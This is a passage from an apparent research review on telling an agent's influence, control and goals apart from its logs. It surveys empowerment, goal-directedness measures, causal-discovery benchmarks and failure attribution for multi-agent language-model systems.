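Even if a log meets the first four premises and we can conclude that an agent's actions changed an outcome, the agent may not have been aiming for that outcome. The fifth premise, that measured influence reflects a goal, is meant to connect the agent's effects to its aims. Testing it requires separating influence, control and goals.

An agent influences an outcome if changing its actions from outside would change the outcome. A system controls a quantity, in Kennaway's sense, if it uses a source of energy to keep that quantity close to a set value despite other influences. The energy condition excludes a nail, which holds things in place without using energy. A system's behaviour is goal-directed if the system behaves that way because of the results that behaviour tends to produce.

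| System and outcome | Influence | Control | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch set by coin tosses, and its lamp | Yes | No | No |
| A ball in a bowl, and its position | Yes | No | No |
| A thermostat, and the temperature at its sensor | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| An airline agent with a broken upgrade tool, and the cabin | No | No | Yes |

The coin-driven switch transfers 1 bit per step to its lamp, the most a two-state lamp can receive, yet the switch has no goal. The ball has no energy source to oppose a sustained push, though it can look purposeful when it rolls back to the bottom after a push.

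It is easy to misidentify what the thermostat controls. Kennaway points out that a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat responds only to its own temperature. It is less clear whether the thermostat also has a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that a thermostat adjusts its output to its surroundings, yet most people would not call it a true agent. The paper also warns that outside constraints can stop a capable system from achieving what it otherwise could. The airline agent is constrained in this way when it keeps calling a tool that can't change the cabin.

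### The most an agent could do

Empowerment is the most influence an agent could have on what it later observes. In the version based on directed information, it is

empowerment = max I(actions → observations)

where the maximum is over all the policies available to the agent. The agent's actual policy doesn't enter the formula unless the analyst restricts the maximum to that one policy.

In the server room, the agent that steers well transfers only about 0.007 bits a minute to the temperature. If the heater allows the random part of the heating to have a variance of up to 3, the one-minute empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 3), or 1 bit. An agent could transfer that much by heating at random and ignoring the thermometer, but the temperature would then have a variance of about 41, four times its variance with the agent switched off. Empowerment describes what the heater and the room make possible.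 Similarly, an airline agent with permission to delete every reservation has a lot of empowerment over the database, even if it never deletes one.

### Plasticity and the conservation law

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterpart to empowerment, called plasticity, for the other direction. An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures how much the agent's observations influence what it does. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the agent's observations are the environment's outputs. In a two-player poker game, for example, how much Alice influences Bob is the same quantity as how much Bob responds to Alice.

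A conservation law connects the two directions. If A is the whole sequence of actions and O the whole sequence of observations, with an action first at each step, then

I(A ; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

where the last term uses only observations that came before each action. To see why, start from the mutual information, which is the entropy of A plus the entropy of O minus the entropy of both together. Each of these entropies is a sum over steps, taken in the order in which the symbols appeared. Subtracting step by step leaves, for every observation, the drop in uncertainty from knowing the actions so far. For every action, it leaves the drop from knowing the earlier observations. The two sets of drops are the two directed informations.

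For example, an airline agent tosses a coin to decide which of two flights to offer. The customer accepts that flight and asks for an aisle or a window seat, with equal probability, and the agent books the seat. The agent's choice of flight gives 1 bit of information about the customer's reply, and the customer's choice of seat gives 1 bit about the agent's next action, so the two sequences share 2 bits.

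Abel and colleagues generalise directed information so that the law also holds for any part of a run, given what came before it. They also show that the sum of empowerment and plasticity over the same period has a fixed upper limit, so a high value of one limits the other. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn the most and control the least. In the room at the other end, the lever fully determines the light.

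Plasticity fails in the same way as the Granger value of a controller with no randomness. In a deterministic environment, the agent's actions so far already determine every observation, so the observations add no information and plasticity is zero, even for an agent that reads all of them.

### Which side is the agent?

Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule that turns a history into an action, possibly at random, and an environment as a rule that turns a history into an observation. They remark that swapping the two sets of symbols turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Directed information uses only the two sequences and their order, so it can't show which side is pursuing a goal. In the flight example, each side scores 1 bit.

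Comparing the scores doesn't show which side is in control either. For the agent that steers the server room well, the Granger value from heating to temperature is 0.01, while the value from temperature to heating is about 4.5. Someone who assumed that the side with more influence was in control would conclude that the room was steering the agent.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they also show that the environment's empowerment equals the agent's plasticity, and its plasticity equals the agent's empowerment. If an agent meets the condition with a particular environment, that environment therefore meets it too.

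A system can also have a clear objective and no measured influence. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) computed policies that maximise plasticity. In a small problem with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In a larger grid, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where it could move freely or to one where it landed on a random square whatever action it took. It headed for the random room.

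### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) brings in goals by defining an agent as something that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and heads left or right over ice. It lands where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and heading left 30%. If the researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also start heading left if they leave the cheese mostly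 on the right but change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the other way.

The researchers have to change the rule across many trials, rather than the result of a single trial, so that the mouse can learn about each change. They can then test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse lands. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

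Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. The procedure requires someone to change how the environment works, let the system learn of the change, and measure its new policy, so a log alone is far from enough. They leave to future work the question of when observational data would be enough.

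By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

A language-model agent may be an exception, since it can respond to new information in its context even though its weights are fixed. For example, a developer could swap what two airline tools do and update their descriptions to match, but keep their names. An agent trying to get the customer the right cabin should then swap its calls, while one that has only learned to call whatever is named "upgrade" will keep calling the tool with that name.

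Adaptation also helps to separate intended influence from side effects. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. One of them, Tom Everitt, had proposed this design in an earlier paper with other researchers so that the recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the developers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions, and so the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

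### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result.
2. For every level of success an agent could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals.
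3. Pick the one that best predicts the system's actual actions, and take the average log probability it gives them.
4. Subtract the average log probability from guessing every action with equal probability.

Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, with an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. An even guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

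This measure can rank systems in the opposite order from transfer entropy. An action chosen by flipping a fair coin scores zero for every goal, however much influence it has. An agent that always takes the single best action gets the highest possible score, but its transfer entropy is zero because its actions aren't random.

Doing well on a task is also weaker evidence of aiming at it when the task is easy, because more policies do well. In a test on a grid with a cliff, the best policy's score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the researchers lengthened the goal region from one square to two.

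A log can supply the actions for this calculation, but not the predictions, which depend on what other policies would have achieved. MacDermott and colleagues state that computing the measure requires running various policies in the environment. The analyst also has to choose which variables the goal might concern, and the results can be seriously misleading, as the broken upgrade tool shows. Suppose the agent calls the tool exactly when a customer asks for business class. Its score for the cabin is zero, because no policy can change the cabin. But the tool does change the price, so the agent scores the full 0.69 for charging business-class prices to customers who ask for business class. The measure would fail to detect that the agent was trying to upgrade these customers, and would instead indicate a pricing goal that the agent probably didn't have.

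The score can also change when the situation does. In the T-maze of Déletang and colleagues, both agents score about 0.64 nats for reaching the pill in the observed runs. Once the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, agent B would still score 0.67 nats, but agent A, which followed the floor, would score almost zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that measuring under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

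They also criticise the earlier method because it requires the analyst to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule for where the cheese goes, and can find an agent in one description of the mouse but not in an equivalent description without those labels. Their own measure avoids the labels and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. But changing the consequences seems more informative for deciding what an agent was trying to do, because it can distinguish two goals that happened to coincide in the log.

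### Disturbing the outcome

In psychology, perceptual control theory treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. It offers a simpler experiment, the test for the controlled variable, which Kennaway describes as a way to find controllers. The experimenter guesses which quantity a system is controlling and disturbs that quantity. According to *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, if the system doesn't cancel most of the disturbance, the experimenter rejects the guess and tries another.

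Someone could test the server room by adding a portable heater that warms it by one degree a minute. Since 95% of any deviation carries over to the next minute, the temperature should rise to 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 degrees, above the target if nothing opposes it. With the agent that steers well, the average temperature settles 1 degree above the target, and the agent's own heating falls by 0.95 units. With the agent that ignores the temperature, the average rises by 20 degrees. Both agents had the same Granger value, 0.01.

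The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the system to handle, as Kennaway stresses, and the system has to be able to perceive it. If someone secretly changed a cabin back to economy, an airline agent that never rereads reservations would not correct it. The agent wouldn't be controlling the cabin, but might still have been trying to upgrade it. The test also doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a system with more elaborate goals. A ball in a steep bowl resists a push too, so the experimenter has to work out how far the system would move passively, or check whether the resistance stops when the power is off.

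Watching without disturbing can be very misleading, even for people. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed 102 people a video of two people holding pens in the opposite loops of a knotted rubber band. One moved a pen around a whiteboard. The other had been told to keep the knot over a dot, which required roughly opposite movements. Nobody guessed this instruction, and many thought the person was drawing something. In a later study, asking viewers to watch the knot made no detectable difference, with 5 of 40 guessing correctly, compared with 4 of 39 asked to watch the pen.

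Ranking outcomes by measured influence would produce the same mistake. The pen movements completely determine the drawing, which was a side effect, while the knot hardly moves. In the server-room example with no randomness, the Granger value was 0.64 for the corridor, which the agent wasn't regulating, and 0 for the room, which it was. So when an agent controls something well, the fifth premise can point to the wrong outcome.

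### Where the agent ends

All these tests assume that the analyst knows which part of the system is the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that which part counts as the agent is always a choice. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a "reference frame" that the observer brings.

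The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Goals are just as flexible. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal, and a rock to have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this, since what their method labels a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes.

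What counts as the agent affects where a fault is attributed. If the agent is only the language model, the broken upgrade tool is part of the environment, but if the agent is the whole product the airline deployed, including its tools, the fault is in the agent.

One reply is to look for boundaries that a system creates for itself. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests defining an agent as a physical system that defines and maintains its own causal borders. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly locates an autonomous system's most basic goal in its own organisation, which works to remain viable, so no observer has to assign that goal. This approach may work for organisms, but a language-model agent has no obvious self-maintained border, because developers decide which tools and memory it has and when it stops.

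A better reply is that a result can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Once two analysts agree to treat the heating program as the agent and the room's temperature as the outcome, whether the portable heater raises the temperature by 1 degree or by 20 doesn't depend on what either of them expected. Willett and colleagues likewise hold that a person's behaviour has a correct goal, which in their experiment was the instruction about the knot. Some frames also give better predictions than others. Treating a rock as wanting to roll downhill, for example, doesn't improve on the predictions we can make from gravity alone. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

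The boundary that gives the best predictions is not always the right one for attribution. If one company supplied the model and the airline wrote the upgrade tool, settling a refund dispute between them requires separating the model from the tool, even if treating the two as one system would predict the bookings better.

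## How discovery algorithms do when the true causes are known

An agent's log can violate several of a discovery method's assumptions at once. The log of a customer-service run may be short, its statistical patterns may shift as the conversation goes on, and it may omit whatever upset the customer. Researchers test methods on data whose true causes they know to find out how much of the causal structure each method can recover in such conditions.

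Tests on data with known causes mostly compare three families of methods. Regression-based Granger methods use linear regression to look for Granger causality between every pair of variables. Conditional-independence methods remove links as FCI does. PCMCI, the best known of these for time series, first picks out likely causes of each variable, then tests each link while holding fixed the likely causes of the two variables it joins. Neural methods replace the linear regression with a neural network. One of them, cMLP, trains a network to predict each variable and penalises the network for using inputs, so that it drops those it doesn't need.

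### Breaking one assumption, then two

Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), in *TCD-Arena*, simulated systems of five or seven variables and broke one assumption at a time, at five levels of severity. They tried 33 kinds of violation, including hidden drivers, measurement noise, missing values, effects that cancel and causes that change partway through. Ten methods attempted the resulting series, for about 30 million runs in total. (The conference abstract of *TCD-Arena* gives 27 violations and over 50 million runs, probably because it describes another version of the experiments.)

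The main score is the number of links a method misses or wrongly adds, divided by the number of true links. A perfect method scores 0, and one that reports no links scores 1. When the exact delay of each link was ignored, linear Granger regression had the best average score across all the violations, 0.33. VARLiNGAM, which adds a step for finding effects within the same time step, scored almost the same. PCMCI scored 0.45, about the same as a simple table of delayed correlations. When the delay also had to be correct, VARLiNGAM did best with 0.41, and PCMCI (0.60) did slightly worse than the correlations (0.58).

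Even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers used the true answer to choose each method's cut-off for reporting a link. The comparison also favours linear regression, since most of the simulated systems were linear and PCMCI used only linear tests. On one kind of nonlinear data, a nonlinear test improved the score of PCMCI+, a later version, from 0.47 to 0.42. The nonlinear test took about a hundred times as much computing, and plain regression still scored slightly better, at 0.40.

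Stein and colleagues set the severity of each violation separately, according to how much it hurt the correlation baseline, so the benchmark can't show which violation is the most harmful overall. Some comparisons within a group are still informative. A hidden driver that affected variables after a delay gave Granger regression an error score of 0.46, while drivers that affected several variables at the same moment gave only 0.05. This makes sense, because the same-moment drivers took a new random value at each step, so one variable's past contained no information about the driver's next effect on another. The advertising schedule behind the useless visitor forecasts was the more harmful kind of driver, since it affected the forecast before it affected the visitors.

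The methods also did much worse when they looked back too few steps. When the true delays went up to three or four steps and the methods could use only one or two, the error score of Granger regression rose from 0.42 to 0.78. Allowing two steps too many raised it only to 0.47. An analyst who is unsure how long an agent's actions take to have an effect should therefore include more lags rather than fewer, if the log is long enough.

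The researchers also tried two combinations of violations. The first combined a random shock that moved all the variables at once, as a network outage might slow all of an agent's tools, with a measurement error that distorted all the readings. With the exact delay required, Granger regression scored 0.41 under the shock alone and 0.40 under the error alone. Under both, it scored 0.99 and the best method scored 0.93, which is close to total failure. The second combined the two kinds of hidden driver, and it raised Granger regression's score only from 0.46 to 0.53. Two combinations are too few for a general rule, but they show that testing violations one at a time can badly underestimate the damage from several together.

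### A different winner

Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) judged neural methods more favourably in *CausalCompass*. They ran eleven methods more than 110,000 times, under eight departures from the standard conditions. Half of their basic settings were linear. The others used the Lorenz-96 equations, a standard example of chaotic behaviour, in which each variable depends on products of its neighbours.

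A neural method performed best in most scenarios, though no single method was best in all of them. This held with hidden drivers, heavy measurement noise, 40% of the values missing, and half the variables reduced to yes or no. To find out why, Yi and colleagues removed parts of cMLP, one of the neural methods. Without its nonlinearity, it remained competitive on linear data but did much worse on the Lorenz-96 data. Without the penalty for using inputs, it did worse on both because it reported more false links.

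Adding a trend and a seasonal cycle did the most consistent damage in the linear settings, making every method markedly worse. Long-running agents could easily face this problem if, for example, an airline's customers write more at weekends and its traffic grows each month. The neural methods were also sensitive to units. Rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 made all four substantially worse on the nonlinear data, though it makes no important difference to linear regression, because the coefficients adjust.

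The advantage of neural methods is unclear because Yi and colleagues compared the best method of each type, and they tested four neural methods but only one conditional-independence method. In the main results, they also used the true causes in each dataset to choose each method's settings. They report the same overall conclusion with a single choice of settings for all scenarios, but making that choice also required knowing the true causes. These are unknown in a real log, so nobody would know which neural method or settings to trust.

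### German rivers

Simulations contain only the complications that someone thought to include. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the flow of real rivers, where the true network is known because water runs downstream. Its data come from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, recorded every 15 minutes for five years. Rain is a hidden cause that affects many stations at once, and the delays between stations vary because a fuller river flows faster.

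The researchers cut the network into thousands of small pieces and scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also included a baseline that ignores timing and assumes that smaller rivers flow into larger ones.

*TCD-Arena* includes a further test on 500 of the five-station pieces, using its own error score. Its results appear below beside those from the simulations and from *CausalRivers*. All three columns ignore the exact delay, and DYNOTEARS is a method that searches for a small set of links that fits the data well:

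| Method | Simulations: errors per true link | Rivers: errors per true link | Rivers: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger regression | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| PCMCI | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Causal Pretraining (neural) | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Delayed correlation | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Smaller river into larger | – | – | 0.75 |

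Granger regression did best in the original river study, but it beat the size rule by only 0.05. On chains of three stations, a version of the size rule that links each river to the next larger one did best, scoring 0.81 against 0.79. The rule works because it draws on the researchers' knowledge of rivers, which the general-purpose methods don't use.

On three-station pieces of the river network, Granger regression's score fell from 0.82 to 0.71 when the researchers hid an upstream station that fed two of the others. There were only 24 such pieces, because rivers rarely split. Using only a dry month, when rain couldn't act as a common driver, raised PCMCI's score from 0.60 to 0.69 on one part of the network. Granger regression did about as well with that month as with all five years of data.

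An analyst could easily choose a method based on one column of the table and reject it based on another. DYNOTEARS has nearly the worst ranking score on the rivers but the lowest error score. The two measures reward different things, and the researchers tuned the methods differently.

Training on similar systems helped more than switching between standard methods. Causal Pretraining is a neural network that learns from simulated examples to turn a set of time series directly into a causal graph. After further training on Bavarian rivers with known links, its ranking score on five-station groups from eastern Germany rose from 0.65 to 0.86, the best result on that set. Similar training might work for agents if developers could produce enough runs with known causes.

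### When the scale gives the answer away

A method can also score well on simulated data for the wrong reason. Suppose X affects Y and Y affects Z within the same time step. Each effect has a coefficient of 1, and each variable has independent noise with variance 1. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance would recover the causal order without analysing any relationship between them.

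Predictability can be a similar clue. Causes explain none of the variance in X, half of the variance in Y and two thirds of the variance in Z. An algorithm isn't given the causes, but it can estimate how well the other variables predict each one and sort the variables by that estimate.

According to *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024), Reisach and colleagues found in 2021 that a popular algorithm, NOTEARS, stopped performing well on simulated data once they rescaled the variables. They conjectured that it had been exploiting the order of the variances. Ng and colleagues later suggested another explanation, that rescaling breaks NOTEARS's assumption of equal noise in every variable.

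Lohse and Wahl extended the measure to time series. Their score is the share of cause-and-effect pairs in which the effect has the larger variance, excluding pairs in which each variable affects the other. A score of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about causal order. The score was only 0.54 to 0.58 in typical simulated series, but about 0.7 for same-step effects. DYNOTEARS, which adapts NOTEARS to time series, found same-step links more accurately when this score was higher, while its accuracy on delayed links hardly changed. In the climate-like data of a 2019 competition, the score was about 0.9, and the winning team had exploited this pattern in the variances.

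Variance and predictability can also reveal the causal order in real data, but not always in the same direction. Lohse and Wahl examined 17 datasets from the Causal Chamber, a pair of laboratory devices with known physics. The variance score was at least 0.9 in 16 of them. Measurements of extreme flows on the Danube scored 0.07, so variance nearly always fell downstream. Predictability scores were instead high for the rivers and low for the Causal Chamber. The study's published version also found that the value of scale as a causal clue depends on the domain, according to a summary by the research centre CERTAIN.

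Yi and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that time-series methods don't generally depend on this shortcut. Most did about as well after the researchers gave all the variables the same variance, and a neural method related to NOTEARS did much better.

Sorting by variance would be a bad idea for an agent's log. Recording a delay in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies its variance by a million without changing any cause. Good control can also make an effect vary less than its cause. In Kennaway's simulation, the disturbance affects the perceived quantity, but the controller keeps that quantity almost constant, so sorting by variance would put the effect before its cause.

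### A microprocessor running games

A microprocessor is closer to a software agent than a river is, because it executes instructions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. They recorded the simulated chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

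For the Granger analysis, they averaged the switching activity in five regions of the chip, much as an electrode averages the activity of nearby neurons. Two regions belonged to the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The others included the status bits, the registers (small stores for data) and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic.

The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it also found an influence between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In Pitfall it missed an effect that any engineer would expect, that of the accumulator on the registers. The inferred links changed from game to game even though the wiring was the same.

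Jonas and Kording don't trace these errors to particular assumptions, but several assumptions clearly fail. The chip is deterministic, so its parts have no random variation of their own. The program in memory determines what the decoder, registers and accumulator do next, but it was not among the five recorded signals, so it could act as a hidden common cause. Averaging over regions and smoothing over time also blur the order of events. An agent's instructions have a role similar to the program's, but a good log can include them.

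Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the researchers knew those transistors had no direct role in setting it. They suspect that the activity and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game. The phases of a coding agent's work could produce the same kind of association.

The researchers also disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect, and some transistors were necessary for only one game. If only Donkey Kong failed without a transistor, that transistor was necessary for the game, but it performed a simple function, such as part of an addition, rather than one specific to Donkey Kong. Similarly, if an airline agent fails whenever someone removes its calendar tool, the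 tool is necessary for the task but may not be responsible for the agent's good decisions.

### What carries over to agents

These studies give good reason to distrust a causal graph inferred from an agent's log alone, but much less reason to prefer a particular algorithm. The standard simulations had 250 to 1,000 steps, and the full river records about 175,000, while a coding agent may take a few dozen actions. *TCD-Arena* includes series of 6 to 76 steps, but treats them as a violation of the normal conditions. *CausalCompass* makes its yes-or-no variables by cutting continuous signals at their midpoint, which is quite different from an agent choosing between a refund and an upgrade. None of the three benchmarks uses text.

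Feedback is probably the largest gap in these benchmarks. The simulated systems can contain delayed loops, but *TCD-Arena* leaves out coarse sampling and loops within a time step, and rivers mostly flow one way, so their data contain little feedback. None of the benchmarks is built around a controller that monitors an outcome and acts to keep it near a target. The scores therefore don't show how the methods would handle the server-room agent, whose effect is harder to detect the better it works.

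The benchmarks score only whether a method finds that a link exists. With software, reading the code is often enough to establish that, since an upgrade tool that writes to the database can change it. An airline needs to know how much the agent's call changed the customer's outcome, compared with some other action or agent.

In some ways agents are easier than rivers. Their developers can often save the full context, read the tools' code and run the same task again. A fair benchmark should make use of this:

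- The true effects should come from changing actions in saved runs and measuring the results, so that they don't depend on the methods under test.
- The logs should have realistic lengths and contain the original text, tool calls and timestamps. Some should come from many runs of one task, and others from a single run.
- The agents should include a good controller, one with no randomness, and one whose actions do nothing but correlate with success. Hidden drivers, drift and faulty tools should appear separately and together.
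- Researchers should fix each method's settings and cut-offs before seeing the answers. Any training should use different tasks from the test.
- Methods should estimate the size of an effect and be able to answer "undecided". A confident wrong answer should cost more than an honest refusal.

It would also need simple baselines as strong as the river-size rule. One could attribute each failure to the last action before it, and another to the first tool call that returned an error. If researchers usually plant faults just before the end of a run, the first rule will score well without any causal analysis. Moving the faults around would lower its score, much as rescaling the variables lowers the score of a method that sorts by variance.

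## Causal discovery on the logs of language-model agents

The best-known test for methods that find causes in agents' logs relies on people's judgement. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of language-model agents. The agents in each team have different roles and work on a question that usually requires searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, which contributed one run each, with 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs, with up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, which engineers designed by hand.

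Each run has a label naming one responsible agent and one decisive step. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method picks the exact step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

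### Labels that always name an agent

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and making the later actions correct too, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Taken literally, this definition compares the team with one that makes no mistakes from that step onward, so even a harmless slip would count as decisive if it came first and the task was still solvable. The annotators' guideline seems closer to ordinary judgement, since under it they look for the agent that made the most serious mistake.

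The definition allows for failures that no agent caused. If the answer isn't on any website the team could reach, no correct action would have produced it, so the run has no decisive error. The guideline nevertheless instructs annotators to "decide one single agent" when no agent has made an obvious mistake. The annotators visited websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it, but the labels could not show that it was missing.

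In all 184 runs, Who&When labels an agent as the cause of the failure, never the environment. If the benchmark included the airline's broken upgrade tool, the label would have to name an agent as the cause of the economy seat. A program that attributed every failure to an agent would never be marked wrong for overlooking the environment. Who&When can therefore test whether a method finds the right agent and step, but not whether it can tell an agent's effects from those of its environment.

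Later benchmarks have mostly kept this format. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also asks for a responsible agent and a step, and *Aegis* (2025) asks for each faulty agent and the kinds of error it made. Methods use a similar format. The prompt in *CoLFA* (2026), for example, has a language model pick the decisive step and defines the responsible agent as the one that wrote it.

The step labels are also uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours on Who&When, and before discussion each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. *DoVer* (2025) re-annotated part of the benchmark and found 14 doubtful cases. In some, the agents had attempted the task several times and made a separate mistake each time. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the annotators' first-round agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the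 Flow of Success* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the definition, which requires annotators to imagine an ideal correction whose results they can't observe. It adds that single-step labels miss failures that took several errors to produce.

### From features to a ranked list of steps

Zhang and colleagues' own methods use a language model to read the log. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time until it sees a mistake, or do a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for causal structure in the log's statistics.

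One part of their method tries to identify the responsible agent. It draws an arrow from one step to another whenever the first step's output forms part of the second step's input, then reverses every arrow. It calculates a Shapley share that measures each agent's importance to the team, and multiplies it by how much the outcome improves in a simulation where that agent performs normally. It then selects the agent with the highest score.

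The other part, called CDC-MAS, looks for the decisive step in four stages:

1. **Features.** It describes each step by its technical complexity, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its content. A neural network also condenses the task, the agents' settings and the dynamics of the run into a list of numbers, the context vector.
2. **Independence tests.** It tests which features are independent of each other given the context vector, and links those that aren't. FCI and PCMCI use the same basic idea.
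3. **Edge orientation.** It decides which way the remaining links point, using the context vector as a stand-in for whatever might confound them.
4. **Effect ranking.** It estimates the strength of each link with a local linear regression, multiplies the strengths along every path from a step to the final outcome, and adds up the paths.

For example, suppose a search step affects a calculation with strength 0.5, the calculation affects the outcome with strength 0.4, and the search also affects the outcome directly with strength 0.1. The search step's total effect on the outcome is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, before an adjustment for context. The final ranking combines this total with the simulated benefit of correcting the step and a measure of confidence.

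The table compares the results with those of the three prompting methods, which used GPT-4o and had access to the correct answer to each question:

| Method | Agent accuracy, algorithm-built teams | Agent accuracy, Magentic-One | Step accuracy, algorithm-built teams | Step accuracy, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
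| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% |

The new method's gains in step accuracy look large. At naming the agent, however, GPT-4o did almost 6 points better on the algorithm-built teams when shown the whole log, and the new method led by only 1.6 points on Magentic-One, or about one run in 58.

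### Assumptions that agents' logs break

Ma and colleagues state a theorem that CDC-MAS recovers the true causal structure as the data grow without limit. The theorem assumes the causal Markov property (each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are known), faithfulness, and "contextual sufficiency", which requires the context vector to capture all confounding.

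Faithfulness is doubtful when agents check each other's work. If one agent repairs every error in another's web searches, the outcome is as good after a bad search as after a good one. An independence test would then remove the link from search to outcome, as it would for Kennaway's controller. Copying causes a different problem, because if one agent always repeats another's answer word for word, no test can determine which agent a third step relied on.

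The assumption of contextual sufficiency is even harder to believe. Ma and colleagues list fluctuations in external services among the hidden confounders and say that these leave traces in the run. A slow web service could make one agent give up early and another time out, but the context vector can account for the slowdown only if the traces are enough to infer it almost exactly. As in the forecasting agent example, even a very good summary can leave a large error. And if the vector also summarises what happened after a step, conditioning on it can remove part of the step's real effect.

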